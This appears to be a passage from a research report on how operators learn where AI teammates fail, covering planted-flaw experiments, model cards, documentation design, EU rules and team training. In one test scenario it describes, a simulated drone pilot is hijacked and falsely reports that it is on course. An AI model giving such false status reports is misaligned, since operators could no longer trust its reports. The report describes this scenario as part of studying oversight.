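On average, workers came closer to the best possible choices as the rounds went by, but one worker's record shows how uneven the process can be. Marvin failed on every small circle, a rule an instructor could have given this worker in one sentence. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles only, and then lost money on small blue ones. The worker learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour did not matter. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

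The researchers varied the complexity of the rule behind Marvin's errors. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when objects had more visible features. The number of possible rules helps to explain this. If each object has three features with two possible values each, a rule can require either value of each feature or ignore it, which makes 27 possible rules. With six features there are 729, and each mistake the worker sees leaves far more of them possible.

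They also varied how consistently Marvin followed its rule. The last column in the table follows from the payments.

| Marvin's error rate on the problem objects | Error rate on all other objects | What happened | Average gain from accepting Marvin on the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Workers learned the boundary | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | Workers learned it, with more difficulty | 4 cents |
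| 70% | 0% | Workers learned it, with more difficulty still | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | Correct choices stayed near 50% | 1 cent |

Inconsistent errors are hard to learn from because a mistake could mean that the worker has the wrong idea of the rule, or that the idea is right and the error was random. When errors occur on both sides of the boundary, every surprise is ambiguous in this way. The payments probably made matters worse in that condition, since even a worker who knew the boundary perfectly would have earned only a cent at a time by trusting Marvin.

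The experiment favoured learning. Workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well, feedback that operators in the field often lack. The researchers had 25 workers in each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

### What knowing the boundary is worth

Suppose an AI teammate identifies vehicles from the air. It is right 95 percent of the time in clear conditions, which make up 70 percent of cases, and 60 percent of the time in clutter, such as a street full of parked cars. The operator is right 80 percent of the time in both conditions.

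| Who decides | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always the operator | 0.80 | 80.0% |
| Always the AI | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 | 84.5% |
| The AI in clear conditions, the operator in clutter | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 | 90.5% |
| The operator in clear conditions, the AI in clutter | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 | 74.0% |

Team performance improves by six percentage points when the operator knows where the AI is weak, even though neither teammate becomes more skilled. An operator who mistakes the AI's weak areas for its strong ones does worse with the AI than without it.

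The gain depends on the operator recognising clutter. If the operator misjudges the conditions in a fraction *q* of cases, the team is right in 90.5 − 16.5*q* percent of them. Once *q* exceeds about 0.36, the team would do better leaving everything to the AI. The gain also depends on the AI being worse than the operator in clutter. If the AI were right 85 percent of the time there, it would still make more mistakes in clutter than elsewhere, but an operator who took over would make even more. Operators therefore need to know where the AI does worse than they would, which is a smaller set of conditions than those where it sometimes fails.

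Taking over also costs time and attention. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a formula for this. If a correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β, doing the task personally costs λ in effort, and the human is right with probability *a*, a person should accept the AI's answer when its probability of being right is at least

*a* − λ / (1 + β).

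With *a* = 0.8, an effort penalty of half a point and a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the threshold is 0.55, so the operator should leave the task to the AI even in clutter. If the penalty per mistake is 4 points, the threshold rises to 0.7, and the operator should take over in clutter. Operators should therefore use the same AI, with the same error boundary, differently in a warehouse and in a combat zone.

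Talone's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether people use information about a robot's reliability when they have it. In a virtual-reality simulation, participants guarded an area's perimeter while a robot searched inside for target objects. Depending on its surroundings, the robot was right either 90 or 10 percent of the time. Compared with participants who received minimal information about the robot's reliability, those who received full information, including the factors that affected it, relied on the robot more when it was doing well and less when it was doing badly.

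Talone also varied the consequences of the robot missing an object, but this did not change how appropriately people relied on it. Warning operators that mistakes are serious therefore does not replace telling them where to expect mistakes. However, a drop in reliability from 90 to 10 percent is unusually large, and telling operators where to expect mistakes may help less when a robot's reliability varies less.

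### Planted flaws in a StarCraft teammate

Some of the best evidence that people can work around an AI's failures comes from a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's part in it. Participants fought small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II* and could choose whether to use an AI helper that had learned to play by trial and error.

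The researchers planted flaws in the helper so that it would do badly in about a third of the attacks. In certain situations it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. One flaw took effect when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After each battle, participants could replay the helper's actions and see which features of the situation had led to each one.

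After studying these explanations, participants predicted the helper's successes and failures better and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations. Participants became better at deciding when to use the helper, and many also changed how they fought beside it. Those who understood its flaw in the bottom left quarter positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of that area so that the helper would keep working, which they could not have done knowing only how often the helper failed.

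Participants did not give up their first ideas easily. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, whose commercial computer opponents rarely fail badly, and after a few failures some called the helper terrible and avoided it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, for instance as "scared of the big enemies", when it was following a rule as simple as attacking whatever was nearest. Showing participants sharply contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour helped, as did having them read the explanations aloud and reflect on them.

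The researchers had written the planted flaws as rules, so a short, correct explanation existed. Each flaw was a single combination of features with no exceptions, the form that the assembly-line workers found easiest to learn. The researchers had simplified an earlier version of the game because they judged it impossible to explain the AI's behaviour to a non-expert in the hour available.

### Whether a simpler AI makes a better teammate

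Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler and more consistent AI may produce a better team than a more capable one that is hard to predict. A variation on the vehicle example shows how this could happen. Suppose operators cannot tell from their screens which cases will be cluttered for the AI. Their best option is to rely on it always, and the team is then right in 84.5 percent of cases. A second AI is right 93 percent of the time in clear conditions and 50 percent in clutter, but operators can recognise at a glance the cases it handles badly. Alone it is right in 80.1 percent of cases, but when the operator takes over in clutter, the team is right in 89.1 percent.

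*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* tests AI systems trained to maximise the value of the team's decisions instead of their own accuracy. On hospital data for predicting which patients would die, a simple AI trained this way lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the score the team would actually have achieved on those patients fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The study had no human participants and used a formula to represent a perfectly rational person who knew how far to trust the AI. It shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but gives little reason to expect a large gain from choosing another.

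If better familiarization could teach operators to recognise the first AI's bad cases, their team would reach 90.5 percent and beat the team with the simpler AI. An organisation choosing between two systems should therefore ask how long operators need to learn each one's failures. It should also ask how often the supplier will update the system, because an update can change which cases the AI gets wrong.

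### Recent work on patterns of error

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different situations, and research has only begun to compare the effects. Seven years after *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people mind when an AI fails at things that humans find easy. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents.

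Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who took the failure rates at face value and did not mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants lowered their bids as failures increased, but by much less than the evidence justified. The bids may have been low partly because participants doubted the instructions they had to write for the tool. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

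To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how well an AI's limits match what a person expects, from clarity, which is how certain the person is about where those limits lie. A pocket calculator is nothing like a human, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without hesitation. If clarity is what matters, operators could work well with an AI teammate that fails in strange ways, as long as they know about those failures. The experiment did not vary clarity, so this remains a hypothesis, and the *StarCraft* players who dismissed true explanations as senseless are a reason to think that strangeness is a problem in itself.

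People also look for the wrong signs of reliability. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that the features that made people trust an explanation were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. Overall, teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from the AI and gave up a correct answer because of it 1.7 percent of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Even operators who are experts at the task need to learn which signs to trust, and that an AI's agreement with their first guess is a poor one.

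### How much the inner workings matter

Specialists disagree about whether operators should learn how an AI teammate works or only what it does. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for teaching how a system works. Drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. People who learned how a music recommendation system worked formed more accurate mental models of it and liked its recommendations more.

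Rismani and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing assistants wrote a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the rest watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. People who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people overconfident in it.

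The result may be fragile. In a pilot study with eight people, 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who had seen the explanation contained mistakes, compared with 22 percent for the others. The planted mistakes were also unrelated to how the assistant generated text, so the explanation did not help people find them. By contrast, the cruise-control drivers had learned the logic that determined when the car would behave unsafely.

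That difference may explain much of the disagreement. A mechanism is worth teaching when it lets operators foresee failures. For example, a pilot who knows that the AI aircraft navigates by a map loaded before take-off can foresee a failure on the day a new radio mast goes up. Other details mainly make operators more confident. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, about a small ground robot that works with an infantry squad, suggests that seeing a robot's reasoning clearly may matter less to its teammates than whether it does its job.

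### Whether anyone can state the boundary of a learned system

All this assumes that someone knows where the AI fails, but even the developers of a system that learned its behaviour from data may not know. Druce and colleagues trained an AI to play the video game *Amidar* about as well as a person and then tried to explain its moves. Their explanations made no sense, and they discovered why when they changed the game slightly. The AI's score collapsed, even when they made the game easier by removing enemies. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met instead of learning general rules. The only accurate description of its error boundary was that it might fail in any unfamiliar situation.

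Language models are more flexible, but their failures are also hard to summarise. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. In the vehicle example, the clutter pattern is well worth teaching because it accounts for 12 of the AI's 15.5 errors per hundred cases, a coverage of 77 percent, and has an error ratio of 40 to 60, or 0.67.

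The researchers looked for groups of school mathematics problems in which the model got at least one in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They found five such groups for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, covering 37.6 percent of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2 percent. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, but the comparison suggests that as models improve, their obvious weak spots shrink and their remaining errors become more scattered. Operators would then have fewer rules to learn, but those rules would protect them from a smaller share of the failures.

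Stringham and colleagues also taught failure patterns to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Eighteen became better at predicting when a model would fail. But their accuracy fell from 50 to 8 percent on questions about machine learning and from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the patterns to questions they did not fit. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and no comparison group took the test twice without being taught. A true description of a failure pattern can evidently still mislead people who cannot tell which cases it covers, so operators need examples of cases it covers and cases it does not.

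AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, present another difficulty besides scattered errors. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, in which case no rule about the task alone can separate its successes from its failures. Its operators then face the same problem as the assembly-line workers whose AI made errors on both sides of the boundary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats reliability as separate from capability. It examines whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it degrades gradually or fails abruptly when conditions change, and whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail. More capable agents are not necessarily more reliable in these ways.

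Where developers cannot state a boundary, they can still answer those questions for operators and report the conditions under which they tested the agent and how often it failed in each. An operator can then check the agent's work more closely in untested conditions.

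## Writing documentation that operators can use

Developers already have a standard form, the model card, for reporting how they tested a system. Bowers and colleagues adapted it for the participants in their game. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

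Much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend suits operators. They want developers to report results separately for each condition that matters, including the equipment and the surroundings, because face detectors, for example, often do worse in dim light or humid air. They also want a list of uses to avoid, inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and a new model card for each version. In one of their examples, the first version of a program that detects abusive comments did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version did much better, so the first version's card would have misinformed readers about it.

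Mitchell and colleagues name seven kinds of reader, from software developers to policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, but none who work beside the model while it runs. Their sample card for a program that finds smiles in photographs gives four error rates, by age and gender. From these figures they conclude that the program may be better for finding smiles than for ruling them out. This is the part a user could act on, but it appears in their article and not on the card.

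Even a correct error rate can mislead an operator. Suppose a search aircraft spots a person in 80 percent of the map squares that contain one and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the empty ones. If the developers test it on 500 squares with a person and 500 without, it raises 400 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 2.4 percent of its alarms are false. In a real search, perhaps 10 squares in 1,000 contain someone. The aircraft then raises 8 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so 71 percent of its alarms are false. A crew that expects 2.4 percent will soon stop believing the aircraft, while one that expects seven false alarms in ten will check each picture. To give the crew the right figure, the writer has to know how often a square on a real mission contains a person.

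Suppliers' model cards often lack the material needed to write documentation for operators. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compares cards with AI ethics guidelines and finds that developers concentrate on capabilities and reliability and neglect explainability and user autonomy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examines 18 popular cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Twelve had explicit passages on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and six had none. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a much larger set of cards, in which the sections on testing and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Whoever writes for operators will usually have to ask the people who tested the system for the missing information.

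Short documents are easier to use. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a long report on the risks and benefits of an AI system, using 235 responses. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, AI developers rated the card 67 and the report 59, and compliance experts rated them 69 and 58. Operators on a mission have far less time to search a report than these participants, who were writing emails.

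### A specimen page

The page below is for an imaginary aircraft that searches for missing hikers under the direction of a ground crew. All the figures are invented.

| Heading | What the crew reads |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2. New since 4.1: it turns for home at 25 percent battery instead of 20. Throw away older pages. |
| Send it to | Open ground, day or night, in wind below 35 km/h. It finds 8 people in 10 there; a ground team finds 5. |
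| Search on foot | Woodland. It finds 3 people in 10 there; a ground team finds 6. |
| "Person found" | About 7 in 10 of these are false, mostly deer and warm rocks. Look at the picture before you send anyone. |
| "Area clear" | On open ground it still misses 2 people in 10, so search the likeliest squares twice. In woodland, treat the area as unsearched. |
| Where it goes next | The nearest unsearched square. It takes no account of paths, or of what the family told you. |
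| The Hold command | It stays where it is, using battery, until you release it. |
| If the radio link drops | It searches for five more minutes, then flies home. Keep other aircraft out of its area. |
| If it circles one spot | It has lost its position. Order it home and mark its last three squares as unsearched. |
| Never tested in | Snow, smoke, or a valley with another aircraft in it. |

The network's design, training data and test methods belong in a reference manual for technicians. The last line matters most for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because its full error boundary may be unknown.

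Usable documentation pairs each limit of the AI with a sign the crew can see and an action it can take. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, wrote eight warnings of this type for drivers. One explains that lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car within its lane, needs a camera view of the lane markings. In fog it may work badly or switch itself off, so the driver should be ready to steer. But seven of the eight warnings end with an instruction that begins with "Always", such as always staying alert to the traffic. Because these instructions apply at every moment, they do not help a driver decide when to take over.

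### What happens when a description leaves out the limits

A writer may want to leave failures out so as not to put operators off. Beggiato and Krems tested the effect of leaving them out in an experiment published in 2013, which is also covered in Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a realistic description of adaptive cruise control, which covered the failures that drivers would meet. Another read an idealised description that omitted them, and the third read a wrong one that included failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks, with an identical cruise control.

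The drivers filled in questionnaires about how the system worked and how much they trusted it. While driving, they did an unrelated visual task. Drivers do less of such a task when they expect trouble, so Beggiato and Krems used the drivers' pace on it to measure situation awareness.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Readiness for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Rose steadily | Drivers slowed down on the side task when a failure was likely |
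| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did so only after meeting the failure once |
| Wrong | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were already less watchful for the false failures by the second drive |

With experience, all the drivers' mental models moved towards that of the realistic group, but the first description still mattered. Drivers given the idealised description met each failure unprepared, which is harmless only in a simulator. They also trusted the cruise control less and less, while the realistic group came to trust it more. The failures were the same for everyone, so the idealised group lost trust because the failures surprised them.

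In Beggiato's study, false warnings lowered trust only at the beginning, because drivers tended to forget failures that they never met. Beggiato concludes that more information is better in the long run, but this is too reassuring, because drivers also forget real failures that they never meet. In a follow-up, 15 drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over the same route in two months. Learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, but the limits that had not come up tended to fade from drivers' mental models.

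Operators cannot tell from experience whether a failure is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. They will forget documented failures that they rarely encounter, and for a high-risk team, one of those may kill someone. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, for example on the car's display. The crew of the search aircraft would most need reminders about parts of the documentation that no recent mission has involved, such as what the aircraft does when the radio link drops.

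### An owner's manual, a lesson and a simulator

Drivers learn about a car's limits from the owner's manual, if at all. Zhang and colleagues reviewed manuals from 12 carmakers and found that the same kind of cruise control had different names, such as Smart Cruise Control and Distronic Plus. The speeds at which drivers could activate it also varied, and the manuals gave limited guidance on when it might fail.

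They then recruited 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. Twelve read pages from the original manuals. Twelve studied a lesson on a tablet, with summaries and pictures of situations in which the systems fail. The other twelve practised eight such situations in a driving simulator. Each session took 30 minutes. All the drivers took a quiz before the training and right after it. Within a week they drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways and with a researcher beside them, and then took the quiz a third time.

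The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the researchers' statistical model predicts for a middle-aged female driver. The figures for other drivers differ by up to nine points, but the gaps between the groups stay the same.

| Quiz | Manual | Lesson | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, before training | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| True/false, straight after | 92 | 86 | 75 |
| True/false, after the road drive | 89 | 89 | 81 |
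| Multiple choice, before training | 17 | 16 | 24 |
| Multiple choice, straight after | 66 | 83 | 64 |
| Multiple choice, after the road drive | 63 | 76 | 66 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lesson worked best, but its advantage over the manual was statistically significant only on the multiple-choice questions given right after training, and only just (*p* = 0.048). The manual group did at least as well on the true/false questions. With twelve people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

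On the road, the lesson group switched on lane-keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of safer and better-informed use, but they measured only how often drivers switched the systems on and how long they left them on. Frequent activation may mean that drivers chose the right moments, or that they had to keep switching a system back on. The measurements also don't show whether drivers took over in time when a system reached its limits.

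There was also no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from repeating the quiz, though probably not all of it. The AAA Foundation's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* reports an experiment with 78 drivers in which a modest amount of information about adaptive cruise control and its limits produced large differences in mental models and performance.

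The manual's good results are poor evidence that handing people a manual is enough. In the experiment, the researchers picked out the relevant pages, gave readers half an hour in a laboratory and tested them afterwards. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite a market-research report that car buyers get about 30 minutes for the entire handover of a new vehicle. An organisation that wants the laboratory result has to set aside working time for reading, mark the relevant pages and test operators afterwards. On these figures, a well-designed lesson adds less than getting operators to read carefully, though it may be a more reliable way of getting them to do so.

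### A manual for supervising agents

Adaptive cruise control has a short list of known failures, but an agent that works out its own course of action can also surprise its operator by doing something right. Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, raises this problem in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). He was the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters. Aircrews have learned to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, and Search wants a manual that teaches them to expect surprises from an agent and judge each on its merits. The manual would cover supervising agents on every aircraft that uses the same software, much as existing Air Force manuals cover flight testing on all types of aircraft.

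The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one of its corners. A human pilot adjusts the route easily, but an agent may cut the corner to cover more ground. An agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a bombing mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Operators would get probabilities instead of an instructor's intuition, for instance a heatmap from simulations showing how reliably the agent does each task.

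The grade would also go up when the operator has little time to give commands. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres a second. If its operator can check it every 10 seconds, a mistake lasts 5 seconds on average before anyone can correct it, and the jet travels 1.25 kilometres in that time. Search describes a fighter pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and can give a command only once every five minutes. The average delay is then two and a half minutes, and the jet travels 37.5 kilometres. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but the second pilot should give it easier tasks.

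Search rejects three other ways of providing guidance. Senior leaders could direct units on how to use the aircraft in combat, but Search argues that the people who fight should decide what is valuable. The manual for each aircraft could advise crews to expect the unexpected, but that advice is too vague to be useful. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but a policy document is the wrong place for details about a system's parts.

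The objection to vague advice is convincing. So is the proposal to rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, because people tend to assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine. The case against direction from senior leaders is weaker, because Search also recommends that the guidance define operators' responsibilities when conditions change, and commanders will have to decide what those are.

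The hardest part of the proposal is judging a surprise on its merits. Search gives no rule for doing so, and an operator with a few seconds cannot do it when an aircraft turns towards another. On the first live flight with the new software, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent it to a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a collision. This was the traditional response to a surprise, and it was sound. A manual could keep that response for a short list of surprises that operators must stop at once, such as leaving the patrol area or closing on another aircraft, and leave the rest to their judgement.

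A shared manual would also need separate reliability figures for each type of aircraft, because the same software with a weaker sensor will fail in different situations. Search adds that reliability figures from a simulator apply to combat only as far as the simulated conditions resemble it. The proposal is based on experience from flight tests, and a trial would be needed to show whether crews with such a manual make better decisions than crews without one.

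### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to supply instructions for use. *Article 13* requires these to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that deployers, the organisations that use the system, can understand. *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are.

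These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028.

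The EU has weakened its existing duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, which an organisation could do without checking whether its operators understand a particular system.

Many high-risk teams fall outside the Act. It exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and aircraft and cars come mostly under their own safety laws, which the EU intends to bring into line with the Act's requirements. Where the Act does apply, the instructions are written for the deployer, such as a hospital. Instructions that satisfy the hospital's legal department may be no use to a nurse on a night shift, so the hospital will still have to turn them into something like the specimen page.

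### How documentation goes wrong

Supervisors can often tell what is wrong with a document from how its readers behave.

| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too technical | Operators can repeat an error rate or a formula but can't say what they would do differently because of it | Replace each figure with a condition they can recognise and an action |
| Unread | Operators who received the document make the same mistakes as those who didn't | Set aside time for reading and ask questions afterwards |
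| Silent on limits | Failures that the developers knew about surprise operators, and trust falls from one mission to the next | Get a list of failures from the test team and add every new surprise to it |
| Hard to apply in the first missions | Operators answer questions correctly but act late or go back to old habits | Rehearse each line of the page once and begin with easy missions |

Operators may not know what a document says because they haven't read it or because it is too technical. A supervisor can tell which by giving an operator the document and a practical question, such as whether to search a wood again after the aircraft has reported it clear. An operator who just hadn't read the document will find the answer in about a minute. If several careful readers can't find it, the writer has to rewrite the document.

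Operators may not notice when documentation leaves out a system's limits, because they cannot ask about a failure they have never heard of. Airline pilots were in that position when Boeing left the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system out of their manuals. Developers and testers are best able to spot such gaps, so they should compare the operators' documentation with their own list of known faults before anyone uses the system.

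Even with a good document, operators may struggle in their first missions, like the readers in the Georgia Tech game who needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. An operator who has read that the aircraft circles when it loses its position still has to recognise the circling on a busy screen, remember what it means and find the right command. Until the operator has done that a few times, a colleague should be there to point out the circling.

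## Training operators together with the AI teammate

Joint training lets operators practise recognising documented failures, such as the search aircraft's circling, in a setting where mistakes do no harm. Without it, they might not encounter some of these failures for years.

The National Academies committee found that three methods of training human teams had worked consistently for decades: procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training. The committee said it was still an open question whether they would suit teams that include an AI. Researchers who study AI advice have added a fourth method, practice on selected cases.

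| Method | What operators do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Guided mission (a form of procedural training) | Carry out a normal mission while an instructor talks them through it | Operators don't yet know the controls or the routine, or departing from the routine is dangerous |
| Cross-training | Swap roles with the AI teammate, then swap back | A person can do the AI's job, at least in a simulator |
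| Perturbation training | Carry out a mission while the instructor disrupts it | Operators know the routine and have to be ready for situations outside it |
| Selected cases | Decide case by case whether to rely on the AI, see the outcome and write down a rule | The work consists of many separate judgements, such as reading scans |

### Guided missions with a scripted pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) trained 30 three-person teams to photograph ground targets with a simulated drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text chat. For every target, the navigator had to send the pilot the location and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then had to agree on a speed and altitude that suited the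 camera settings. Finally, the photographer had to tell the others whether the picture was good so that they could move on.

The participants were 60 people aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, who took the roles of navigator and photographer. The researchers told them that the pilot was a computer program with limited language, but a person in another room played the pilot from a script, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This let the researchers stage failures at chosen moments, but no participant worked with a real AI.

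Each team studied slides for 30 minutes and then flew a 40-minute practice mission, in which a researcher guided the participants through their tasks. The researchers assigned ten teams to each of three slightly different versions of this training.

| Training | Slides | Pilot's behaviour in the practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Roles, controls and the routine for each target | Waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting information |
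| Coordination | Also showed what information each teammate could see and encouraged participants to share it | Waited only 20 seconds |
| Calibration | Also described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes, so that participants would have to be persistent | Answered late once, and the researcher had participants resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning |

After that, every team flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. The researchers called it an autonomy failure when the pilot misunderstood or made a wrong decision, and an automation failure when the equipment broke down.

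| Failure | Kind | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot keeps asking for information it has already received | Autonomy | Keep sending it until the pilot understands |
| The pilot uses the wrong speed and altitude for the target | Autonomy | Keep sending the right settings |
| A hijacked pilot heads for an enemy location and reports that it is on course | Autonomy | Notice the deception and alert an outside intelligence contact |
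| The photographer, or in another mission the pilot, loses flight data | Equipment | Send the data from a teammate's screen |
| The photographer's messages no longer reach the pilot | Equipment | Pass them through the navigator |
| All the screens go dark in sequence | Equipment | Realise that everyone has the same problem and agree on the settings early |

Teams usually had seven minutes to overcome a failure and take a good photograph. The researchers excluded an eighth failure, which combined the two kinds, from the analysis.

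Johnson and colleagues drew their hypotheses from an earlier experiment, in which the researchers compared the three most effective teams with the three least effective. Teams overcame equipment failures by sharing information quickly, and autonomy failures by persisting with the pilot. Johnson and colleagues therefore expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures.

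### What the training changed

To measure how well teammates foresaw each other's needs, the researchers counted two kinds of message. Status reports, suggestions and plans counted as information offered, while questions and repeated requests counted as information requested. The anticipation ratio is

information offered ÷ information requested.

A team's ratio of information offered to information requested can rise because members learn to volunteer what others need, or because they stop asking. A team that offers information 60 times and requests it 40 times has a ratio of 1.5. If its members learn to volunteer half of what others used to request, the counts become 80 and 20, and the ratio rises to 4. If they still offer information 60 times but mostly give up asking and make only 15 requests, the ratio is also 4. The ratio therefore needs a second measure, such as how fast the team works.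 Johnson and colleagues had one, a score for each target that started at 1,000 and lost one point for every second the drone spent near it and 200 points for a missed photograph.

| Result, compared with control training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming autonomy failures | More likely (*p* = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No improvement | No improvement |
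| Score per target | Higher (*p* = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (*p* = 0.030) | No significant difference |
| Trust after the last mission, one question | No significant difference | Higher (*p* = 0.002) |
| Trust, eight questions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Coordination training was designed for equipment failures, but it did not help with those and helped with autonomy failures instead, contrary to both predictions.

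Johnson and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Teams could overcome two of the three autonomy failures simply by continuing to send the pilot correct information, and coordination training had made them quick to send information. In the equipment failures, a photographer whose messages no longer reached the pilot had to find another route for them, but teams had practiced only the usual route in training.

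Calibration training gave participants accurate expectations and told them to be persistent, which the autonomy failures required, yet these teams did no better than the control group. One reason may be that only the pilot could fly the drone, so participants who recognised a failure could persist or give up but could not take over. Knowing when to distrust a teammate is more useful when the operator has another way to do the job. For example, a surgeon who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can examine the scan directly.

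Trust ratings held steady in the calibration group, but this does not necessarily mean that the group's trust was well calibrated. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale after the first and fifth missions, and Johnson and colleagues interpret the steady ratings as resistance to the effect of failures. By the fifth mission, however, the pilot had misunderstood orders twice and flown towards an enemy location, so participants whose trust fell may have judged it more accurately. The researchers did not compare trust with the pilot's actual reliability, and a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity did not show the same pattern.

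These results come from ten teams per group, each facing three autonomy failures, so each group had 30 chances to overcome one. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects. The result for the target score is also less firm than its *p*-value suggests, because the analysis treated hundreds of targets as independent observations even though each team had photographed dozens of them.

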